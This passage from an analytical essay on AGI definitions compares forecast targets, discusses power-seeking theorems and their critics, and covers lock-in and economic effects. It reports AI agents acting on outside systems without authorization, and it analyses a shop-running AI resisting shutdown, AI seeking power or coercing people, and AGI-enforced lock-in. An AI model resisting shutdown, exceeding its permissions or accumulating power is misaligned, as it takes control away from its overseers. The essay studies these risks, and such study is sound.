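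### How much of the control definition do they meet?

Current systems meet the requirement of causal effects. Luna's orders reached suppliers and its job offers reached applicants without an owner having to act on a plan. Unwanted effects also count. During tests in 2026, several agents acted on outside computer systems without authorization, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* refers to "multiple high-profile hacking incidents" involving autonomous agents that year.

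Current AI systems partly meet the requirement of direction. On software tasks that take people a few hours, the best systems choose actions that lead to the goal, notice many of their errors and finish most of the time. But on real research tasks of four to eight hours, OpenAI's agents failed about two times in three. Nobody can say from METR's data how often current systems would succeed at a single month-long task, because reasonable formulas give Claude Mythos Preview a success rate anywhere from less than 0.1 per cent to almost 10 per cent.

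Breadth includes both the range of situations a system can handle and the range of goals it can pursue. ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that at least one system can handle unfamiliar situations when the rules are fixed and the results of an action appear at once. The evidence is much weaker for situations where success is slow to appear or a matter of judgment. Breadth of goals has been studied less, because most of these tests pair each situation with a single goal. Andon could test it by giving Luna another goal from the first section, such as closing the shop without debts, and checking whether Luna changed its orders and prices to suit.

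ARC Prize's results partly settle whether the credit belongs to an algorithm, since they support the first section's choice to credit the model together with its harness. The remaining test would be to run the same model and harness in several towns, with the same budget, and see whether the results are similar where customers have never heard of Luna.

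## How do forecast dates depend on the definition?

Forecasts published in 2026 put the arrival of AGI, or something like it, anywhere between 2027 and the end of the century. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and many are also predicting different events. Before comparing two dates, we need to know what would have to happen for each to be right.

### What has to happen

Metaculus is a website where volunteers make and update forecasts of future events. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* gives the original terms of an AI question from January 2020. A single system has to pass a Turing test that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots. It must score 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret. On the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam,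 it must match the 75th percentile of students after training on fewer than ten SAT papers. It must also learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play. The system has to be unified enough to explain its exam answers, for example, so a bundle of four specialist programs wouldn't count. If people dispute a claim that a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it.

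Metaculus now calls this target "weakly general AI". In August 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027. By July 2026, after a year of rapid progress, it had moved 16 months later, to August 2028. One possible reason is that someone has to demonstrate the system or credibly claim that it meets the terms, and developers have little reason to keep SAT papers out of a new model's training data or make it learn an old Atari game.

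A separate question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, and the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions. The system also has to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions and do well on broad tests of knowledge and programming. The median forecast in July 2026 was October 2032. An earlier copy, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has a median of April 2030, and the middle half of its forecast runs from 2026 to 2038.

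*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of computer scientists, economists and technologists. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the panel's median date was 2050. Together, the two answers imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80 per cent). The institute's superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave 2047 on the same assumption.

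The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower target called the Automated Coder. AI reaches it when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition compares two hypothetical companies, one without human engineers and one without AI tools, so the share of code that AI writes doesn't show whether AI has reached the target. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

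The project's forecasts changed again in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Zvi quotes the new forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The project now expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Since a superhuman researcher would have to write its own code, the Automated Coder should come no later. Zvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute figures predate METR's estimate, so their forecasters may have changed their minds.

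Other researchers have chosen a target between the coder and the researcher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports some tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

### Two questions for one group of researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the best available experiment on how forecasts depend on the event being forecast. It surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues. Some of them forecast "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people.

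In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task by 2047, and the same chance of full automation by 2116. Researchers answered the next survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024, and it came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the dates were now 2042 and 2098, which reduced the gap from 69 years to 56.

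The two groups answered different questions, and differences of opinion between them can't explain a gap that large. Grace says in *FAQ* that the survey assigns people to questions at random, so each group should contain about the same mix of optimists and pessimists.

But the definitions don't seem to justify the gap either. A job consists largely of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job. Full automation should then come at about the same time, not half a century later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the difference to economic deployment, which it says full automation requires. But AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", though some may have thought about adoption anyway. It may also be easier to imagine a machine doing "every task"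 than replacing a particular surgeon or teacher. Portfolio says the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why the gap is so large, but they think the definitions and the way they asked the questions may both contribute.

Forecast dates also depend on the form of the answer. Some respondents estimate the probability of an event within 10, 20 and 50 years, while others name the year by which it will reach a given probability. Someone with settled beliefs would give the same forecast either way. Grace says earlier surveys found that answers are sensitive to apparently unimportant choices like this, so the survey keeps both versions.

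One response is to pool the answers about tasks and occupations, as AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does for the 2023 survey, along with other changes to the analysis. The median expert then gives a 20 per cent chance that it will be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. Experts still disagree a great deal after this pooling, and a quarter of them put the chance by 2048 at 1 per cent or less.

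The surveys have other weaknesses. About 10 per cent of the people invited to the latest one replied, and its authors think it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. Grace recommends treating the dates as rough estimates. But because respondents were randomly assigned to different wordings, the surveys can still show how wording affects the answers, even if the dates are wrong.

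### A population that doesn't need people

Ajeya Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI, which she thinks "practically begs to be watered down". *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a different milestone, a completely self-sufficient AI population. This population consists of AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on. It is self-sufficient if the AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

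Just to stay switched on, the systems would have to maintain and eventually replace their power supply, buildings and hardware. They might make their first extra copies by using the same chips more efficiently. To make more after that, their robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build somewhere to house them. To keep growing, the systems would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science well beyond what people know.

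Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin had proposed a similar working definition of AGI in 2025. Unlike his definition, Cotra's milestone depends on deployment as well as capability. Suppose an AI system could run every power station in the world, but people still do the repairs and nobody has built robots to do them. If everyone died, the system might fail before it could build those robots, so it would not have reached her milestone.

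She considers this an advantage. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers to race to automate once AI can handle every part of its own production. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years, because the industry is lightly regulated and likes new technology. AI companies could also take over the work of slow suppliers. She wants a forecast to reveal disagreements about the future, such as hers with someone who thinks this automation would take decades. The milestone also suits her interest in AI takeover, since AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves.

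In January 2026 she thought a self-sufficient population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within twenty years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

Much of the argument in Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is about robots. Lee recalls seeing small robots deliver lunches at a university. They seemed ready to spread everywhere, but six years later they still hadn't. He thinks humanoid robots lack hands as good as ours and will long be too expensive to repair. Much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory also exists only in its workers' heads. Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies. She expects companies to train AI on the factory workers' knowledge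 because it would be profitable, and future systems to learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. She adds that very capable AI might bypass humanoid robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

A date for this milestone therefore combines a forecast about ability with one about factories. Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, so he may be much closer to Cotra on AGI than their dates suggest. *Astral Codex Ten's My AI Opinions* avoids the problem by giving separate estimates: a 50 per cent chance by 2034 of AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and a 50 per cent chance that AI will actually do half of them within ten years after that.

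### Is the gap in the target or in the beliefs?

The following table compares the targets with the four parts of the control definition.

| Target and central date | Causal effects | Direction | Breadth | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI: August 2028 | Only in tests | Needed for one game | Four tests | One unified system |
| First general AI: October 2032 | Conversation and a model car | Toward the testers' goals | A longer list of tests | One unified system |
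| Automated Coder: mid-2028 in Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast | On one company's software | Toward the company's goals | One occupation | Any group of AI systems |
| Every task: 2042 | Only has to be feasible | As each task requires | Every task | Any unaided machines |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI: 2050, if before 2100 | Only has to be feasible | As each job requires | All mainly non-physical occupations | Not restricted to one design |
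| Self-sufficient AI: more likely than not by 2036 | Infrastructure must already exist | Toward survival and growth | Many situations, one main goal | AI systems plus robots and factories |

The definition that requires machines able to do every task is closest to the control definition, because those tasks would include running a shop at a profit or closing it without debts. Cotra's population would need extraordinary control over its surroundings, but it could qualify without being able to pursue anyone else's goals. It would also qualify partly because of its factories. Buterin's version is closer to the control definition on this last point, since it concerns what the AI could do.

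The two Metaculus dates are about four years apart. Many of the same people probably answered both questions, so most of the gap is likely due to the harder tests in one of them. Forecasters should expect the model car test to take longer to pass than the SAT, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI progress.

The gap between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes mostly from different beliefs about AI progress rather than different definitions. AI that can automate all white-collar work is close to AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Yet the project gives the first a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about a 40 per cent chance of the second by 2050. There are smaller differences, such as that the panel counts AGI as existing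 only if most of its members agree it does, and that it answered before METR's latest estimate. These seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

Cotra's forecast is also earlier than the panel's, although her target is harder in most ways. A population that could invent its own technology for centuries would probably outperform most professionals, though it might not need some of their skills, such as practicing divorce law. If she and the panel had the same beliefs about progress, her date should be later. She and Lee are discussing the same milestone, so their disagreement of at least 40 years is purely about beliefs.

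People can interpret the same definition differently. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. About 22 per cent said it already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years, and 19 per cent expected it in three to five. The sample is small, but some researchers must have disagreed about what existing systems can do, or about how wide a "wide range" is.

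### Can we see control coming?

A common worry about targets based on control is that we could confirm them only when it was too late to respond. Nobody will test Cotra's milestone directly, since that would require removing every human. She expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots are everywhere, and nobody knows whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable. She also says we shouldn't wait for a self-sufficient AI population before taking precautions, because AI might take over the world while still relying on people for physical work.

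The worry is stronger when people forecast loss of control itself. In November Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that he feared humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. In the exchange that Zvi quotes, one reader asked what would follow if we had already lost control three months earlier. An OpenAI employee complained that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence. If forecasters can't agree on what counts as loss of control, they could still be arguing about whether it has happened long after the fact.

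Self-sufficiency is easier to track because it can be broken into parts. Cotra and Lee discuss how many people would still be needed to keep the AI population running. Cotra guesses the number is in the tens of millions today. If it is 30 million, automating 99 per cent of the work would still leave 300,000 people, and getting down to 3,000 would require automating 99.99 per cent. She thinks the last part of this decline matters most, because AI systems might be able to bribe or coerce a few thousand people. Lee doubts the number could fall so low while machines still needed any help, because people would have to be on site at places all over the world, from mines in Chile to telephone poles and crawl spaces.

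Companies could test parts of the chain without endangering anyone. For example, a chip factory could run for a week with its staff outside the building while managers recorded each time someone had to go in. Repeating this every year would show whether the work was becoming less dependent on people. The test would miss the need for people who know how to fix rare breakdowns if none happened that week.

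Cotra and Lee agree that fast growth in cheap, reliable humanoid robots would favour Cotra's forecast, and Cotra says she would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robotics came to a complete standstill. They disagree about specialized robots. If factories automated most of their work with machines bolted to the floor, Cotra would count that as progress toward self-sufficiency, but Lee would see it as a sign that people will keep doing the last 1 to 5 per cent. Progress in either kind of robot wouldn't provide much warning if AI took the other route of inventing tiny self-replicating machines.

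AI companies already provide some early measurements. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved in the work, to AL5, where it is fully autonomous. Anthropic estimates that more than 90 per cent of its AI research and development is at AL3, "AI collaborates", or above. OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. These numbers are available years before anyone expects a self-sufficient population, but they measure how much AI contributes while people are present. To learn how much control AI has, the companies would also need to report what happens to a project when its human staff stop helping.

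## Would a system that pursues goals well gain lasting power?

A system that runs a shop needs a bank account, a lease and the authority to sign contracts. More money would help it get through a bad winter, whether the owner wanted profits, secure jobs for her staff or an orderly closure. Power in general, meaning the ability to affect events through resources, permissions and position as well as skill, seems similarly useful for different goals. Some researchers conclude that a system that pursued goals well enough would try to gain power over people. Others add that the system, or whoever directed it, might then keep that power for millions of years.

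### Why power is useful for most goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the first step of this argument in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. According to the thesis, some things improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them as means. Money and staying in operation are obvious candidates. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined an extreme case in which a machine turns the whole planet into computers to help prove a mathematical conjecture. Critics reply that such fears come from treating machines as if they had human instincts.

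Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, found a version of the thesis that doesn't depend on instincts. They count the goals for which each available action would be best. Suppose the owner of a shop tells the system running it to shut down, and the system has two options:

- Comply, which leaves the system off for good.
- Carry on, and then choose one of three outcomes:
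  - the shop stays open
  - the shop closes
  - the shop becomes a café

A goal here is a ranking of the four final outcomes, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24, possible goals. Being off comes first in 6 of them, and another outcome comes first in the remaining 18. If a system's goal were chosen at random, there would therefore be a 75 per cent chance that carrying on was its best choice, even though none of the goals gives survival special status. If carrying on led to 999 possible outcomes instead of three, the chance would be 99.9 per cent.

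The proof works by swapping outcomes. Swapping "off" with "the shop stays open" in any goal that ranks being off first produces a goal that favours carrying on, so every goal that favours complying has a partner that favours carrying on. The goals that rank closing or the café first are left over, and they favour carrying on too. Turner and colleagues show that the same reasoning works in much larger environments, as long as the options after one action include a copy of the options after the other. It also works for any starting goal, because they count the ways of rearranging that goal's rewards among the outcomes.

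They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and V(s) is the most total reward an agent starting there could collect. E is the average over goals, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent can move at once to any of n outcomes and stay there, its power is n/(n + 1). Its power is therefore 1/2 after shutdown, with one outcome left, and 3/4 when it can choose among three. Unlike empowerment, this measure accounts for how much the available outcomes are worth.

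The result depends on the agent looking ahead. An agent with γ = 0 maximizes only its next reward, so it gains nothing by keeping options open. The conclusions about shutdown are strongest for agents that maximize their average reward over the very long run. In Pac-Man, for example, moving into a ghost leads to a single final state, while staying alive leads to thousands of others. Most ways of assigning rewards to those states favour staying alive, including ways unrelated to the game's usual score.

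Skill also affects which action gives an agent more power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going left leads to a choice of two outcomes and going right leads to a choice of three. Two of the three outcomes on the right can each be reached only by one exact action out of an enormous number. An agent that could find those actions would have more power on the right (3/4 against 2/3), while one that couldn't would have more on the left, where it can reach two outcomes instead of one. Similarly, a person could in principle pick the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say that she has the power to win the lottery.

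### From a theorem to a prediction

Turner and colleagues proved their theorems only for the best possible policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Most real tasks involve hidden information, and trained systems are rarely optimal. The researchers say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

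They also show that seeking power can delay reaching a goal. A row of three rooms is one arrangement that gives the numbers in their proof. A robot can enter at the first or second room, then stay or move along the row, but it can never go back. Entering at the first room keeps all three rooms available, so it gives the robot more power (3/4 against 2/3). But if each room is equally likely to be the best one for the robot's goal, entering at the second room is better two times in three, because the robot reaches the second or third room sooner. Turner's later dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the proof and concludes that power-seeking isn't always useful for most goals.

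In a 2022 follow-up paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli suggested that training with different rewards would give advanced systems different internal goals, and that most choices of reward would produce systems that seek power. They labelled this speculation. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that the suggestion goes well beyond anything they proved.

Thorstad's main objection is that the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than the theorems support. Power may be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it, and an agent may pursue some power without trying to disempower humanity forever. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

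Thorstad also doubts that counting goals tells us much about systems that people design. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most of these actions are wrong, but that gives us no reason to expect a person with ordinary morals to choose a wrong one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers try to choose good rewards, but say it may be hard to find any that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad accepts that this could be true but wants an argument for it.

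His most original example is "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a system can move among but never leave. Suppose the shop's owner replaces the off switch with a Dreamland of nine states. There are now twelve final outcomes, nine of them in Dreamland, so three-quarters of goals favour going in. If most systems would go in, we have an easy way to make them harmless. But if a sophisticated system would realize that the nine states are much the same, its behaviour depends on how it values outcomes, and we can't predict it by counting them.

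I find no good reply to this that keeps the counting argument intact, but we can also ask about a particular goal directly.

An AI system that runs a shop and is told to maximize profit has a reason to resist shutdown if it predicts that it will earn more than whoever takes over. It has no such reason if it predicts that the owner will do better, or if it ranks her instructions above profit. The informal argument therefore still applies to many goals that people might give a system, but we have to examine each goal to see whether it does.

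The step from staying in operation to taking resources needs a separate argument. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares offered one in 2015, with a model that Thorstad also examines. In their example, the universe consists of regions that contain bits, and an agent can use up a good bit in one region to create one in another. Suppose the agent values each good bit at 1 in the region where people live and at 3 elsewhere. It gains 2 for each good bit it moves out of the human region, so it strips that region. With the values reversed, it would bring resources to people. Thorstad points out that designers would presumably choose values that favour people. This is a fair criticism of the model, in which the values are numbers that someone sets, but developers can't set a trained network's values so directly.

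### Capability and permission

A system that sought power would still need a way to get it. In their essay *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that worries about AGI and catastrophe often confuse capability with power. A system's effects depend greatly on the environment people design for it. Luna could order stock for Andon Market because the shop's founders had given it money, and without a way to pay it could only have made suggestions.

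Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there is no critical point in AI development after which people cannot stay in control. They also think that we could identify AGI only in retrospect. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but on the day a company releases a system, nobody knows whether it will transform anything. They contrast this with the first nuclear weapons, where an explosion clearly showed that the project had succeeded, and the weapons affected the war immediately.

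This is a strong objection to definitions of AGI based on its actual effects on society. It is weaker against the control definition, because testers can study in advance what a system would bring about. But it means we can't say how much control an algorithm has without also saying what people have allowed it to use.

Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology makes a related argument in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which calls AGI an illusion that distracts from practical regulation. Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), which introduces an earlier version, lists three fallacies he sees behind fears of AGI: that machines can have general intelligence, that they have human desires and a drive for self-preservation, and that superior calculation will bring them power.

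Instrumental convergence partly answers the point about self-preservation, since a system might avoid shutdown only as a means to another goal. The point about calculation is harder to dismiss. According to a summary of Mueller's article credited to Tess Malone, AI "cannot survive or act in the physical world on its own." It needs electricity, chips and buildings, and people own these and charge for them. A system might design an excellent power station in a minute, but somebody would still have to pay for the construction and wait for it to finish.

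Ajeya Cotra's guess that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people supports Mueller for now. But depending on people doesn't rule out having power over them. Dictators rely on other people to grow food and repair power lines, and they stay in power because enough people keep doing this work.

### Could a system turn skill into power?

The usual reply to both arguments is that permissions and resources are outcomes too, so a system good at steering outcomes could gain them. It could earn money and hire people, as Luna did on a small scale, or persuade its owner to raise its spending limit. It could also take access without asking, as several AI agents did during tests in 2026.

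This reply is more convincing for a system that meets the control definition than for one that only passes tests, because control requires success in many situations, including negotiations with a bank. But even perfect skill can't make up for every bad starting position, just as the best possible chess player can't checkmate with only a king.

The reply also assumes that power grows quickly. Starting with $100,000, a system that earned 20 per cent a year would take about 50 years to reach $1 billion. If it doubled its money every month, it would take just over 13 months. People who expect AI to gain power suddenly usually assume something like the second rate, while the first would leave plenty of time to respond.

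The answer also depends on whether people would respond in time. Suppose that gaining decisive power takes ten separate steps, and that people have a 30 per cent chance of noticing and stopping each one. The system would then have about a 3 per cent chance of completing all ten. If people had only a 5 per cent chance of stopping each step, the system's chance would rise to about 60 per cent. A system that could take one large step instead of ten small ones would face fewer checks, which is a reason to limit how much any single permission allows.

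Other AI systems could also keep one system from gaining lasting power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the knowledge needed to build AI to spread quickly between countries, because hundreds of thousands of specialists have it and most work for private companies. If they are right, a system that tried to gain power would probably face rivals of similar ability, working for people who wanted to stop it. The rivals would offer less protection if they shared its goals, or if one developer gained a large lead before anyone could copy its work.

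Finally, more power has to help the system enough to justify the effort of getting it. A system asked to reorder milk by Monday gains almost nothing from a second shop, while one asked to keep a business profitable for as long as possible could always use a larger reserve. The reply therefore applies best to systems with open-ended goals and least to those with a small task and a deadline.

### How a goal could stay fixed

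Most power doesn't last. The Aztec empire fell after about a century, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI could make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. It defines AGI by capability, as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and its argument doesn't require superintelligence.

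On one definition, a feature of the future becomes locked in when its long-run outcome is uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards. Human extinction would be one example. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, explains why it helps to define lock-in by what will probably happen rather than by what people could change. Rulers might be able to change a society's values but never want to.

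MacAskill describes how a dominant power could lock in a constitution. The power would train an AGI to enforce the constitution, give it authority over the machines that served as soldiers and police, and store copies of the AGI in several places. It would periodically start up an original copy to check that the versions in use still had the same goals. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

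Copying preserves values much more reliably than parents handing them down to children. If three copies of a system each judge a question, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the majority will be wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. With five copies, the figure falls to about 0.001 per cent. But adding copies doesn't help if they all share a flaw, because they will all make the same mistake.

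Learning is a more serious problem than damage to the stored data, because a system that runs a country has to learn new facts, and what it learns might change its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest letting some systems learn while less experienced copies supervise them. For an important decision, the institution could start several copies of the original system, explain the situation to each in a different order, and compare their answers. If the copies couldn't agree, the institution could choose a safe option and avoid the question in future.

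The institution would also have to prevent rebellion. At 2022 prices, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour, so having one AI watch one person constantly would have cost about $88,000 a year. Computing prices have historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Ten years at those rates would reduce the annual cost to about $300 to $15,000. The report suggests that much less than constant surveillance of everyone would probably be enough to prevent rebellion.

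MacAskill adds that rulers could outlive their natural successors, through medicine or as digital minds, and could design new beings who agreed with them. But death may matter less than this suggests. According to an analysis that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Ending ageing does little to keep rulers in power while coups and foreign invasions continue.

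This account of lock-in is far more detailed than earlier ones. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on Cold Takes, calls its author's own discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy". But Finnveden and his co-authors mainly argue that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power. They explain how power might last, but not how an AI system would get it. They also assume that developers can give AI the goals they intend, which nobody has yet worked out how to do.

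MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking control. This is a personal judgment that depends on his assumption that AGI is reasonably likely within our lifetimes and would speed up technological development enormously.

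### What could break the hold

Rivals are the most obvious threat to a locked-in goal, because much of the case for stability assumes there aren't any. MacAskill thinks lock-in could also happen without a single dominant power. A country could fix its own constitution and keep a stable share of world power, or two countries could have AI enforce a permanent treaty between them. Each of the two would need to verify that the other's military AI was loyal to the treaty, which would require a much better understanding of how these systems work internally.

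Drift could come from questions the founders never considered. For example, the enforcers of a constitution that protects every person equally might later have to decide whether a digital copy of someone is a person. Restarting the original system wouldn't settle this automatically, because it would first have to learn about a world it had never seen. An institution could avoid such questions by banning new technology and philosophy, but it would then be less able to cope with anything unexpected. This is especially difficult for a system that has to meet the control definition, since success in unfamiliar situations usually depends on learning.

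Finnveden and his co-authors are less sure about preventing drift than about storing information or defeating opponents. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of change.

Outside shocks matter over very long periods. One estimate they cite puts the risk of natural disasters destroying human civilization at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, civilization would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. They expect AI to do better, because it wouldn't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid blocked the sun. Over billions of years, it would also have to leave Earth, and it might meet an alien civilization too strong for it to control. Much sooner, a hacker might find a flaw that affected every part of a highly centralized system at once.

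An institution wouldn't have to solve all these problems at the start. It could first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to prepare for the next few centuries. Its opponents would have the best chance of stopping it early on, when it still depended on people and had few safeguards. But there might be no single event to warn them, because each increase in stability could look like a reasonable precaution against war or disorder.

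## How do forecasts of the effect on society depend on the definition?

Experts disagree even more about what AI will do to the economy than about when AGI will arrive. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent in total over ten years, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). Steven Byrnes thinks that AGI, if it didn't take over, would make the world economy much more than double every year. The two forecasts are about different technologies. Acemoglu means one that firms use for some of their tasks, while Byrnes means machines that found their own companies. Other forecasts come from growth models that treat AI as labour companies can copy.

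### A technology that people adopt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the first view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to be important, since they count electricity and the internet as "normal" too. But they think it will take decades to transform the economy, because a new technology has to go through four steps, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen.

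Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require changes to organizations, customs and laws. For example, a laboratory trains a better model, a software company uses it to build a program that orders stock for shops, and one shop owner buys the program. It may then take years for suppliers, banks and insurers to get used to shops run this way.

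A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, illustrates the limit on innovation. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tests let it use information that would come too late to be useful. Electricity illustrates the limit on diffusion. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

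Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AGI will arrive at a particular moment, even if it means a single system that can do all economically valuable tasks. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to other work, so the list of valuable tasks keeps changing. Their model fits a capability definition best because it separates what a system can do from the effects of its use.

Data from 2026 mostly fit this model. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census question, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* report, both from August 2026. At that pace, half of firms would use AI within about five years, but "using AI" can mean using it very little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had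 used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

The results of AI have lagged behind its use. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026).

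One would expect a year of flat earnings if firms still had to reorganize, but also if agents weren't very useful. The coding result also has another explanation. Suppose writing code is 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, checking it and persuading people to use it. Making coding 2.8 times faster would cut the total work to 77 per cent of what it was, allowing 30 per cent more releases. A company that had adopted AI perfectly would then show the same gap. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* similarly argues that the cost of human checking limits growth more than the cost of automation does.

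A system that met the control definition could do some of the work that Narayanan and Kapoor leave to people. It could write its own program for ordering a shop's stock and work out how the shop needed to change. They would probably reply that much of what an organization knows isn't written down, so AI has to learn it separately in each workplace, where mistakes are expensive. This would slow down even a very capable system. But a system that learned the work in one shop could pass it on to copies in a thousand others, if the owners allowed it.

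### Labour that can be copied

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider AI that can flexibly replace human workers across most or all tasks. Their argument relies on a growing economy being able to use its profits to build more AI workers, which it can't do with human workers. This is a capability definition, since the argument doesn't depend on whether the AI has goals.

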